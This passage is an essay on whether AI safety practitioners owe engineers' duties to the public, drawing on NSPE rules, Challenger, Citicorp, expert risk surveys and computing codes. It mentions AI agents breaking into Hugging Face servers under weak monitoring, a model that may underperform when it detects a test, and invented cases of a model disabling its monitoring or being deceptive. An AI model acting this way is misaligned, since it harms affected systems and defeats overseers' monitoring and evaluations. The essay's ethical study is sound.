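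The premise about other engineers is the agreement among practitioners that Davis describes, and NSPE sometimes made that agreement hard to keep. Its code had a provision on strikes from 1965, according to NSPE's record of revisions, and until 2001 it forbade engineers to take part in strikes or "other collective coercive action". Under that ban, an engineer who followed the code had to refuse unsafe work but could not strike over it with her colleagues.

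Much of the argument also applies to AI safety practitioners. They often know things about an unreleased model that nobody outside the company knows, most of the people a dangerous model could harm have not agreed to the risk, and the commercial pressure is severe. But practitioners have no licence, so they can't owe the state a duty in return for one. The case for their duty has to rest on what they know and whom the model could harm.

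### Can a professional body decide what is ethical?

In 1980 the philosopher John Ladd published an essay, *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics*, whose subtitle called that quest "an intellectual and moral confusion". He saw ethics as an open-ended activity of examining and criticising reasons. He argued that an association can't settle an ethical question by vote, any more than a medical one. If it attaches penalties to its answers, he thought, it makes them more like laws and treats its members as people who need orders rather than people who can think for themselves. Ladd also feared that codes would make professionals complacent.

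Ladd is right that a professional body can't make an act wrong by declaring it wrong. NSPE declared it unethical to compete on price, though there was probably never anything wrong with doing so. If NSPE's declaration were the only reason to put public safety first, Ladd's objection would succeed.

But the reasons for putting safety first don't depend on NSPE. An association adds a shared expectation, much as a government does when it decides which side of the road people drive on. Neither side is morally correct in itself, but once everyone drives on the right, it is wrong to drive on the left. Similarly, ordinary morality forbids an engineer to help endanger people, but leaves open whether she should go to her manager first, when she should leave the project, and what she can expect her colleagues to do. A code can settle these questions, but she still has to think for herself, because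 NSPE's duty to notify starts from her own judgment that something is dangerous.

Ladd was right to worry about complacency. An association could publish a good code and do nothing when employers fire members for following it, and several engineering societies have come close to doing so.

### Is the duty too vague?

Taken literally, "hold paramount" would forbid nearly everything engineers make. Every car could be safer if its manufacturer spent more, so a company that sells affordable cars has not put safety first. "Welfare" could cover almost anything, and an engineer who needs to notify an "appropriate" authority may not know which authority that is.

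NSPE's Board of Ethical Review uses the clause to rank an engineer's duties once she has found a danger, putting public safety before loyalty and confidentiality. It doesn't read the clause as a demand for the greatest possible safety. Its opinions also narrow the wording, as court decisions narrow a vague statute. In one, the Board distinguished possible improprieties from "a probable or imminent danger" to public health and safety. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions issued before 1980 may no longer be valid.

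None of this specifies how probable the danger has to be. Engineers mostly get that from technical standards, which is why NSPE's rule on refusing to sign refers to "applicable engineering standards". The clause is therefore quite clear about who should win when an engineer and her employer disagree over a known danger, but it gives much less help with deciding whether something is dangerous enough. This is a serious weakness in a field such as AI safety, which has few agreed standards.

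### The Challenger launch

The best-known failure of the public-safety duty is vice-president Robert Lund's decision to drop his objection to launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers under him upheld the duty better, but they did not stop the launch.

Roger Boisjoly worked on the booster seals at Morton Thiokol. In July 1985 he wrote to Lund that the company could lose a shuttle and its crew if it didn't fix them. On the evening before the launch, he and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching in a conference call with NASA. NASA officials challenged the recommendation not to launch, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and Thompson made their case again during the break, but the managers stopped responding. Lund changed his mind, and the managers returned to the call and recommended launching.

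Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation. Joe Kilminster, a vice-president in Utah, signed it instead. McDonald kept arguing with NASA officials that night and told them he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

Under NSPE's rules, Lund was fairly clearly wrong to approve a launch that he believed was unsafe, and his management job didn't excuse it. A note to the current NSPE code explains that real people set and carry out a company's policies, so an engineer's duties still apply inside a corporation.

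Boisjoly had told his employer, and he had also told the client, because NASA's engineers heard the objections on the call. It is harder to say whether he also had to notify another authority. The appropriate people would have been the senior NASA officials who made the final decision, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that they never heard about the dispute. It seems harsh to blame an engineer in Utah for not reaching them overnight, when he had no reason to think that NASA's own staff would keep it from them. McDonald came closest to doing everything the code requires, because he refused to sign and took his objection directly to the client's managers.

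Afterwards Boisjoly and McDonald gave the commission evidence that contradicted their employer's account. Thiokol took away much of McDonald's responsibility, but after members of Congress protested, it put him in charge of redesigning the seals. Boisjoly was unwelcome at work, went on leave and never returned. McDonald's refusal to sign did not stop the launch because someone else at Thiokol was willing to sign. If any of several managers at a company can approve a release, one manager's refusal may only lead to another approving it.

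### The Citicorp tower

Citicorp Center is a 59-storey skyscraper in Manhattan. A church occupied one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, put the tower's four columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. Diagonal steel braces carried the load to the columns. In June 1978, when the building was about a year old, an engineering student called to ask about the design because his professor thought the columns were in the wrong place.

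LeMessurier rechecked his calculations and found that winds striking the tower diagonally increased the stress in some of the braces by 40 percent. He had also learned that his New York office had let the builder bolt the braces' joints rather than weld them, which was cheaper but weaker. He estimated that the building could collapse in a storm as strong as the ones that hit New York once every 16 years on average. A heavy block at the top of the tower, which moved to counteract its swaying, might have reduced the risk, but it ran on electricity and a storm could cut the power.

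He told the architect, his insurer and Citicorp, and proposed welding two-inch steel plates over the bolted joints. City officials and the Red Cross joined the planning. Welders worked at night while the tenants were away. NSPE's *Citicorp Center Lessons* (2026) describes how Hurricane Ella threatened the city during the repairs but never made landfall. The repairs made the tower stronger than originally designed. The public did not learn of the near-disaster until 1995, from an article in *The New Yorker*.

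Hoke judged LeMessurier's conduct "praiseworthy and exemplary" under ASCE's code. LeMessurier checked his calculations with an outside consultant, told the owner about the flaw when he could have hidden it, and got the building repaired before the autumn storms. Textbooks have taught the case in much the same way.

Her column does not discuss the secrecy. Kremer's *(RE)EXAMINING THE CITICORP CASE* describes how Citicorp told the press that the building was in no danger and that the welding was only an extra precaution. LeMessurier told a trade magazine that the tower had well more support than it needed. Officials planned to evacuate 156 city blocks if a hurricane came, but didn't tell the people who lived and worked there. LeMessurier later defended "white lies" as "entirely moral" because they spared people unnecessary terror.

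Some of LeMessurier's colleagues also disputed his account. He said he had considered only winds striking the tower's faces head-on, as the city's building code required, and learned about the bolts after the building was complete. His firm's project manager told Kremer that LeMessurier had studied diagonal winds early on and dismissed them, and that they had discussed the bolts before the firm approved them. If the manager is right, LeMessurier's later honesty with the owner was still admirable, but he had missed two chances to find the flaw before anyone moved in.

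NSPE's Board considered a very similar hypothetical case in 1998. An engineer discovers that an occupied tower could collapse in severe but not unusual winds, and tells the client and the city engineer. They agree to make repairs over several months, prepare an evacuation plan and keep the flaw secret. The Board praised the engineer for reporting the flaw and designing the repair, but found that he and the city engineer had both acted unethically by keeping the secret. It said that avoiding panic was a legitimate aim but did not justify leaving thousands of people in danger for months under an untested plan. In the Board's view, the engineer should have told the client that he would inform the authorities unless the client immediately arranged to do so. The Board acknowledged that the city engineer might count as an appropriate authority, but said that a danger this large should be reported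 to someone higher.

The Board stretched its rule somewhat, because the duty to notify begins when somebody overrules the engineer, and in the hypothetical case everyone had agreed to fix the building. The Board had to rely on the broad duty to hold safety paramount, and engineers can reasonably disagree about what that duty requires. If LeMessurier had insisted on going public, Citicorp might have cooperated less with the repairs that removed the danger. But office workers who knew about the flaw could have stayed home on windy days.

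The false statements are easier to judge. NSPE's Canon 3 requires engineers to issue public statements only in an "objective and truthful manner", and LeMessurier could have refused to comment. He also told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he knew of another building, fifty storeys tall, that was likely to collapse. According to Kremer, he would not name it.

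## Applying that duty when experts disagree about the danger

Suppose an engineer inspects a bridge with a posted limit of 20 tonnes and finds 30-tonne lorries crossing it every day. She knows the bridge is being overloaded. Another engineer could repeat the calculation behind the limit, and the city can close the bridge.

Suppose an AI model breaks into a simulated computer network in three test runs out of ten. One evaluator thinks it could do the same to a real company. Another points out that nobody was defending the simulated network. A third suspects that the model detected the test and performed worse than it could have. They have no manual for settling who is right, so a duty to put public safety first helps them much less than it helps the bridge engineer.

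### What the duty takes for granted

The engineer's duty works best when engineers recognise how the thing could fail and accept a common safety margin, when their peers can check their judgment, and when the person with the duty has some control over the outcome.

Some AI failures are now familiar. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University told AIhub (2026) that people who work on safety-critical systems have known for decades that automation needs a human organisation to monitor it. He also said that OpenAI's monitoring was not very good. An evaluator who finds that nobody is watching her company's agents is in much the same position as the bridge engineer. But no AI system has come close to causing human extinction, and researchers disagree about whether one could.

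Engineers often express a safety margin as a ratio. A bridge that would collapse under 60 tonnes and has a 20-tonne limit has a safety factor of three. AI has no equivalent number. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that developers in mature high-risk industries must show that their activities keep risk below an acceptable level, and proposes the same approach for advanced AI. Somebody would first have to choose that level. NDTV reports that Stuart Russell, IASEAI's president, has asked governments to choose one for each type of consequence.

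Peers can check a judgment only if they can see the evidence and reasoning behind it. LeMessurier could give his calculations to an outside consultant, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for others to verify their claims easily. Better access would solve only part of this problem, because the three evaluators have all seen the same result and still disagree.

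Practitioners also have little control over a release. Executives make the decision, and a rival may release something similar anyway. In *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Forster reports that Russell puts the onus on world leaders, who can act collectively. But an engineer can notify an authority and withdraw from the work without controlling the outcome, so control matters less than it seems to.

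The duty therefore carries over fairly well to dangers like poor monitoring, but badly to extinction, the danger many practitioners worry about most.

### How much researchers disagree

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks them for the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

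AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent, which is higher because some researchers gave very high answers. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

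AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to take its survey, and only about a tenth replied. The sample probably includes too few researchers from frontier developers, since those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts looked for names. The survey question also gives no time frame, and it counts permanent disempowerment as well as death.

Estimates are lower for a narrower question. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100 if progress is rapid.

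Experts give higher estimates when the question is broader. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, but any financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. Some of the disagreement in the headlines therefore arises because people are estimating different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that different wordings produce substantially different results even within a single survey.

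Some of the highest figures come from people who have worked at AI developers. Evan Hubinger, who does alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 percent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These are the views of individuals who chose to speak, and their colleagues may be much less worried.

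Ten percent would be an enormous risk in engineering. LeMessurier estimated that a dangerous storm would come every 16 years on average, or about a 6 percent chance each year, and nobody involved thought that was too low to act on. But his figure came from the weather and the strength of steel joints, so a colleague could have found a mistake in it, whereas the AI figures are informed guesses. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also says that "nobody knows how to estimate it". A worried practitioner can't settle an argument with a sceptical colleague by citing a number like that.

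Researchers also disagree about the remedy. When AI Impacts asked them which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace and 34 percent chose a slower one.

### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

Russell thinks that even the companies' own estimates should be disqualifying. According to Mint (2026), he said at an event in New Delhi that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, while some AI companies publicly put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. He added that engineers at those companies had told him 60 or 70 percent. That last figure is second-hand, and Mint's report doesn't identify the engineers or give their number or the period they had in mind.

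Russell concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", but that doesn't follow from his figures. A 10 percent risk is one million times the nuclear limit, and a 70 percent risk is seven million times. He also compares a yearly limit with a total probability. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10 percent risk is about 1 percent a year, or 100,000 times the limit.

Converting the forecast to an annual risk doesn't help the companies much. The Forecasting Research Institute's slow-progress estimate of 2 percent by 2100 averages about one in 3,700 a year. That is still 2,700 times the nuclear limit, and the event would be far deadlier than any reactor accident.

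Russell compares two different kinds of number, because nuclear engineers calculate failure rates from parts they have tested and AI researchers are guessing. This difference doesn't excuse AI developers, since a nuclear operator who could only guess at the risk would not get permission to run the reactor. Russell's comparison is therefore a good argument for governments to demand better evidence from developers. It gives less guidance to an individual employee, who can't set the limit or refuse the permit.

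### Honest disagreement among engineers

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has considered cases in which competent engineers disagree about safety. In an early case, engineers at one company believed that some machinery was unsafe as designed, and engineers at another honestly disagreed. The Board suggested sending the question to impartial experts, such as a technical society. It added that the worried engineers should refuse to take part in production as long as they held to their opinion.

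NSPE's *Public Welfare*, a later opinion, summarises what seems to be the same case and says only that the engineers were "ethically justified" in refusing, which sounds more like a right than a duty. In both versions refusal depends on the engineers' own beliefs, so they don't have to wait for the other side to agree. The earlier opinion dates from before 1980, so it may no longer be valid.

In a dispute over enlarging a landfill, an engineer publicly challenged a design by two other engineers. NSPE's Board said he was right to raise his concern, and noted that there may be "honest differences of opinion among equally qualified engineers". The Board thought that if the public authorities considered everyone's views and still went ahead, all the engineers should accept that each of them had followed the code.

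This is a sensible way to treat disagreement, but it relies on a public authority to hear both sides and decide. In most disputes over an AI model, the developer decides, and it may employ the experts on both sides.

### Three ways to read the duty

On a precautionary reading, a practitioner must treat a serious possibility of catastrophe as a danger, and refuse to help unless the developer can show that the work is safe. The best argument for this reading is that extinction can't be undone, and experts might not agree until it is too late. The *Challenger* case also supports it, because Boisjoly could not prove that the O-rings would fail, and it would have been absurd to require proof before he could object.

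"Serious possibility" has no obvious lower limit. If 10 percent is enough, about half of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey would have to stop work they think contributes to the risk. The other half would continue, so the people least worried about AI would end up building it. A profession would also have to punish members for continuing work that equally qualified members think is fine.

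A reading limited to settled knowledge avoids this problem by applying the duty only to dangers that the profession as a whole recognises, such as running agents unmonitored. Practitioners would know in advance what the rule required, and a disciplinary body could apply it fairly. But new technologies are dangerous partly because knowledge about them is not yet settled. The rule would not have covered the Challenger O-rings, for example. A company could also keep a danger unsettled by not funding research on it.

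A procedural reading falls between the two. It requires a practitioner who believes she has found a serious danger to disclose it to the people making the decision, document her evidence and the objections to it, and escalate if nobody gives her a proper answer. These duties apply whoever turns out to be right. Her colleagues can judge whether she reported the danger honestly and whether her managers answered, even if they don't agree that it is real.

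Under the procedural reading, a disaster can happen even when everyone follows the procedure. Thiokol's engineers disclosed their objections, but *Challenger* launched anyway. The procedural reading still seems the best of the three as a minimum that a professional body could enforce. Practitioners would still have a duty to refuse to take part when a danger is recognised, and the profession would defend their right to refuse when it is disputed.

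### Three invented cases

The following cases are invented, as are the numbers in them.

An evaluator plans to run a model 300 times to see whether it ever tries to disable its monitoring. After a rival announces a launch, her manager cuts the test to 50 runs. If each run has an independent 1 percent chance of such an attempt, the chance of seeing at least one is about 95 percent in the full test (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) and about 39 percent in the short test (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

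The duty is quite demanding here. She has to tell her manager, preferably in writing, what the short test could miss, and she can't sign a report that implies she ran the full one. If she thinks the cut makes the release dangerous, she has to object and, if necessary, refuse to continue, as NSPE's Board expected of the engineer on the dangerous construction site. But the duty doesn't determine whether 300 runs were necessary, or whether one failure per 100 runs is acceptable. If her manager sincerely thinks 50 runs are enough for this model, she has no standard to cite in response.

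A researcher might review a model and conclude that it is safe to release, yet think that her company's whole programme to build systems much more capable than people is reckless. This position is plausible. Hubinger has said that "the risk from present models is low" while warning that future ones could kill everyone, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

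She should report that the model is safe, because that is what she found. Calling it dangerous as a protest would be dishonest and make her next warning less credible. She should also tell senior management what she thinks of the programme, and object if the company cites her review as evidence that the programme is safe.

It is much less clear whether she may keep reviewing models. Engineers withdraw from an unsafe project, but the duty doesn't determine whether her project is this release or the programme it funds. NSPE also limits engineers to their areas of competence. She is competent to judge the model, but the programme's danger depends partly on competitors, governments and future inventions. Nobody else is clearly more competent to judge that danger, so her limited competence is a poor reason to keep quiet.

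An interpretability researcher examining a model finds a pattern that earlier experiments linked to deception. She thinks the pattern appears in 80 percent of deceptive models but also in 10 percent of honest ones. If she previously thought the model had a 1 percent chance of being deceptive, her estimate under Bayes' rule rises to 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.099), or about 7 percent. A colleague who accepts the same error rates but started at 0.1 percent ends up below 1 percent, though neither of them has made a mistake.

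Her situation is like that of the engineer who noticed a possible defect in a bridge wall, which was outside his field of expertise. She should keep her data, tell the people responsible for the release, ask someone to try to replicate the result and follow up to make sure they try. Going to a regulator would usually be premature with a signal this weak. The duty doesn't settle what she should do if the release is next week and replication takes two months. Under the precautionary reading, she should try to stop the release. Under the reading limited to settled knowledge, she has no obligation to act. Under the procedural reading, she must make sure that whoever approves the release knows about the signal, but they are free to ignore it.

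### Staying or refusing to take part

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed. This raises the question of how someone can believe that an industry has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and still work in it.

The usual argument for staying is that a safety practitioner would make things worse by leaving. It assumes that the company will build the system anyway, that her replacement would probably be less worried or less able, and that her work lowers the risk. If all of that is true, quitting would end her own involvement but increase the danger to everyone else. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at no less than 10 percent. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk,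 according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, which reports on interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research.

Insiders can also press for change together. More than 1,250 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter warning that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately (Information Age, *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*).

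Critics of staying reply that safety staff help the company whether they mean to or not. Their work can make a model fit to sell, and their presence reassures regulators and attracts recruits who would otherwise hesitate. Everyone at the company can also use the excuse "They'd build it anyway." If every engineer reasons that a replacement would do the job, the agreement that Davis describes collapses. Companies make the same excuse about their rivals, and Irving doesn't accept it. According to SMARTmania, he told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far the race is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally.

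A person with a large salary also has a motive to believe that her work is helping. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind made this point when Palisade asked whether the labs' warnings were marketing, and told listeners to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. The interviews can't show how common these views are, because Palisade found people through its own contacts.

Whether practitioners who believe the technology is dangerous should leave depends largely on their job. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from data and gains most of its abilities. Someone who thinks those abilities could kill everyone can hardly claim that improving them makes the world safer, so he was probably right to leave. A researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour is more like the welders who strengthened the Citicorp tower. Telling them to withdraw because the building was unsafe would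 have made little sense.

That comparison is somewhat too favorable to safety staff, because nobody was adding floors to the tower while the welders worked. A safety researcher can keep her job without violating the duty if her work reduces the danger and she gives the public the same estimate of it that she gives her friends. She should also decide in advance what would make her leave, such as a release over her written objection, and tell someone who will hold her to it. If she can't think of anything that would make her leave, she probably isn't staying for the sake of public safety.

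## Codes and oaths written for AI practitioners

NSPE's code binds engineers who join the society, and few AI safety practitioners have a reason to join. Computing societies have written codes that fit AI safety work more closely, and two philosophers and a surgeon have proposed new ones. Most of these texts put the public first, but they offer little protection to someone who does so, and the evidence that codes change conduct is weak.

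### What the computing codes require

In 1999 ACM and the IEEE Computer Society approved their joint *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* as the standard for teaching and practising software engineering. The code requires software engineers to act in the public interest, and to serve an employer only in ways consistent with that interest. They may approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe, and they must disclose dangers to the appropriate people or authorities. The code also forbids managers to punish anyone for raising ethical concerns about a project.

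ACM's 2018 code covers computing in general. The task force that wrote it included Michael Davis, the philosopher who sees a code as an agreement among practitioners. AAAI adopted its own version on 28 January 2019, which keeps most of ACM's text but addresses it to "AI professionals".

Both codes make the public good "the paramount consideration". AAAI's version requires AI professionals to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If their leaders don't act, "it may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but only after careful thought, since a misguided report can also do harm. This duty to report starts earlier than NSPE's, which applies only after an engineer has been overruled. But it is weaker once managers refuse to act, because AAAI leaves members to judge whether they need to go further, while NSPE requires engineers to notify an appropriate authority.

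AAAI's confidentiality rule has an exception for evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's own rules or the code itself. A member may take such evidence to "appropriate authorities", a term the code doesn't define. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. An AAAI member in his position could cite the exception only if the information was evidence of a violation and METR counted as an appropriate authority. The employer could still reply that it had never agreed to AAAI's code.

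Another of AAAI's rules could be quite demanding for frontier developers. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently or not deploy it. AI professionals also have a duty to make sure that someone develops standards of care, where none exist, for systems that society comes to depend on. This is sensible given the field's lack of agreed standards, but because the duty falls on every AI professional, each can easily leave it to the others.

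### Proposals for new codes and oaths

BCS's *Sign our open letter on the future of AI* asks Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards for AI roles, backed by "a robust code of conduct", but it doesn't propose any clauses for that code. The letter states that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity", so a practitioner who thinks extinction is a serious possibility couldn't honestly sign it. A code for the whole field would need to leave that question open.

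The Oxford philosopher Paula Boddington began from the problem that AI researchers don't fully understand or control their systems. Davey (2017) reports in *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington* that she wants them at least to tell people how much they do and don't know, and what the risks are. An evaluator could follow this rule even if her colleagues disagreed with her about the danger. Boddington also credits citizen groups and "maverick" doctors with improving medical ethics by asking awkward questions.

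Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, would like AI researchers to treat misconduct as biologists did after the invention of CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. In *Rob Reich* (2022), an interview by Stanford HAI, he describes how leading biologists and their professional societies adopted a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a researcher edited embryos anyway, other scientists shunned him, journals would not publish him and China eventually imprisoned him. Reich says almost nobody can name an AI scientist whose colleagues have shunned them over a model. He also wants review boards, outside audits and impact statements for AI systems.

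Ostracism requires no licence or tribunal, so AI researchers could start using it immediately. But it works best on people who need journals and conferences, and an engineer at a frontier developer can have an excellent career without publishing. The biologists had also agreed on what was forbidden before anyone did it, whereas AI researchers are evenly split on whether development should go faster or slower.

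In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, the surgeon Dana Suskind (2025) drafted an oath of nine promises, which she named the Hinton Oath after Geoffrey Hinton. Engineers would promise to improve human life, to put the long-term health of people and planet above short-term gain, and to ask before deployment who benefits and who bears the risks. Suskind had the idea while watching her son recite his oath at medical school, and she offers hers as a starting point for people who know the field better.

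Some of the promises would cause problems if engineers followed them literally. One forbids creating tools that nobody can oversee, control or reverse. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't get them back once people have downloaded them, so this promise would rule out open models. Perhaps it should, but many thoughtful engineers would disagree. Another promise forbids building systems designed to deceive, but safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive so they can test whether their methods detect it.

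| Text | Puts the public above the employer? | Requires reporting? | Protects the person who reports? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM and IEEE-CS code, 1999 | Yes | Yes | Forbids managers to punish them | None |
| ACM code, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | Up to expulsion |
| AAAI code, 2019 | Yes | Yes | No | Up to expulsion |
| BCS letter | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
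| Boddington's proposal, 2017 | Not specified | Disclosure of risks and uncertainty | Not specified | Not specified |
| Reich's proposal, 2022 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Ostracism |
| Suskind's oath, 2025 | Only above "short-term gain" | No | No | None |

The 1999 code's protection for people who speak up is weaker than it looks, because it binds only managers who accept the code.

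### Mittelstadt's argument against relying on principles

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled those of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that the resemblance was misleading, because principles work in medicine only with four kinds of support, all of which AI development lacked. He was writing about AI developers in general, so safety practitioners might do better.

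Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and owe each patient a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put that person's interests first. Mittelstadt argues that AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and that their companies' main duties are to shareholders. This has changed a little since he wrote, because Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. But members of the public can't normally sue if the directors get the balance wrong, and the duty doesn't extend to staff. AI safety practitioners do share an aim, which is to reduce the dangers of AI. They still have no patient, but engineers who design bridges don't either, and engineers agreed on a public-safety duty.

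Medicine has also had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and some of its rules came from terrible failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was paternalistic and dealt only with professional conduct. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi doctors' experiments on human beings, and American research rules in the 1970s followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses. Mittelstadt adds that modern medical ethics arose partly to correct the "minimal and unsatisfactory professional morality" that critics saw in the Hippocratic tradition, which is a reason to doubt that a Hippocratic oath would be enough for AI. He thought AI had not yet had a comparable turning point. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 could become one, but engineering societies took decades to put the public ahead of the employer, and it is too early to tell what practitioners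 will learn from it.

Third, AI lacked a proven way to turn principles into practice. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should be fair, but one person may think a fair lending model approves the same share of applicants from every group, while another thinks it ignores group membership. Someone has to choose between these definitions, and agreeing that AI should be fair doesn't justify either one. Medicine has ethics committees, professional boards and a long record of cases to help with choices like this.

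Some developers now write much more concrete rules. Programmers who use AI coding agents often keep configuration files with instructions for the agent. For *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) collected 40,079 of these files from 8,893 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They analysed 702 samples closely and found rules covering 30 categories of ethical consideration. The rules mainly concern the programmers and others who work on the project, whereas public ethics frameworks aim to protect users and society. It is also not known whether the agents follow the rules.

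Finally, medicine holds its members accountable through licences and malpractice law. Mittelstadt noted that ACM and IEEE can only expel a member, who can keep working. This is still true in most places. The European Union's AI Act, passed since then, puts legal duties on companies but doesn't license AI safety practitioners or give them a professional body to answer to. For practitioners, this is probably the most serious of the four problems, because a shared aim doesn't help much if people can abandon it without consequences.

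Mittelstadt also fears, reasonably, that professional codes draw attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical companies. If a company cuts a safety test from 300 runs to 50 because a rival is about to launch, a code that covers only whether the evaluator objected will miss most of what went wrong. But a rule against signing a misleading report would constrain the company as well as the evaluator, provided her colleagues would also refuse to sign.

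### The experiment with ACM's code

ACM intends its code to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it is. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine starting as a lead developer at a fictional company.

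The researchers told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was ACM's code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios on matters such as collecting users' data and reporting problems. For each one, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

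The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among either students or professionals. The result held when the researchers excluded students who had barely looked at the background page. In a press release from NC State (2018), Emerson Murphy-Hill called it admirable for ACM to maintain a code, but said the team could not find any effect on developers' decisions.

News stories may have had more influence. One vignette resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their pollution only during official tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards would have written the cheating software, but about a quarter of the other students would have. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the story changed anyone's mind. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal. The published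 counts imply that 42 professionals would have written the software, half of whom had seen the code.

The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than it first appears. The control group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the researchers were comparing ACM's code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no appeal at all. The groups were also small. With 49 professionals in one and 56 in the other, a difference on a single vignette has to reach roughly 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. On the vignette about reporting, 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code and 59 percent of the others gave the more popular answer, a 12-point difference that could be real or due to chance.

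Vignette experiments can't show what people do when refusing has consequences for them. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions, not actual decisions. Participants faced no repeated requests from a manager and did not risk their salaries. They had also read the code only minutes earlier, alone, and had no colleagues who expected them to follow it. The experiment therefore suggests that briefly reading a code does little to change a person's private judgment, but it can't show what effect years in a profession whose members took the code seriously would have.

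### Existence and enforcement

Research on other workplaces is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues list several studies in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and others that found no effect. Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, also calls the evidence mixed and notes that some critics think codes can encourage crime.

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) is the best-known attempt to combine the evidence, drawing on more than 30 years of research into how the person, the moral issue and the organisation influence unethical decisions at work. According to Mittelstadt's summary, the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and codes helped only when organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. *From Symbolic to Substantive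 Documents* (Kaptein, 2009) similarly argues that a code's effect depends on factors such as its content and how often people in the organisation communicate about it.

The meta-analysis also found, unexpectedly, that several factors predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted unethical intentions. This is another reason not to rely too heavily on vignettes.

Companies that enforce their codes may be better run in other ways, so enforcement may not explain all of the benefit. A company can also enforce its own code against an employee who embarrasses it, as OpenAI says it enforced its rules on sensitive information. But a professional code has to work when the employer is doing wrong, and we can learn little about that from evidence about company codes.

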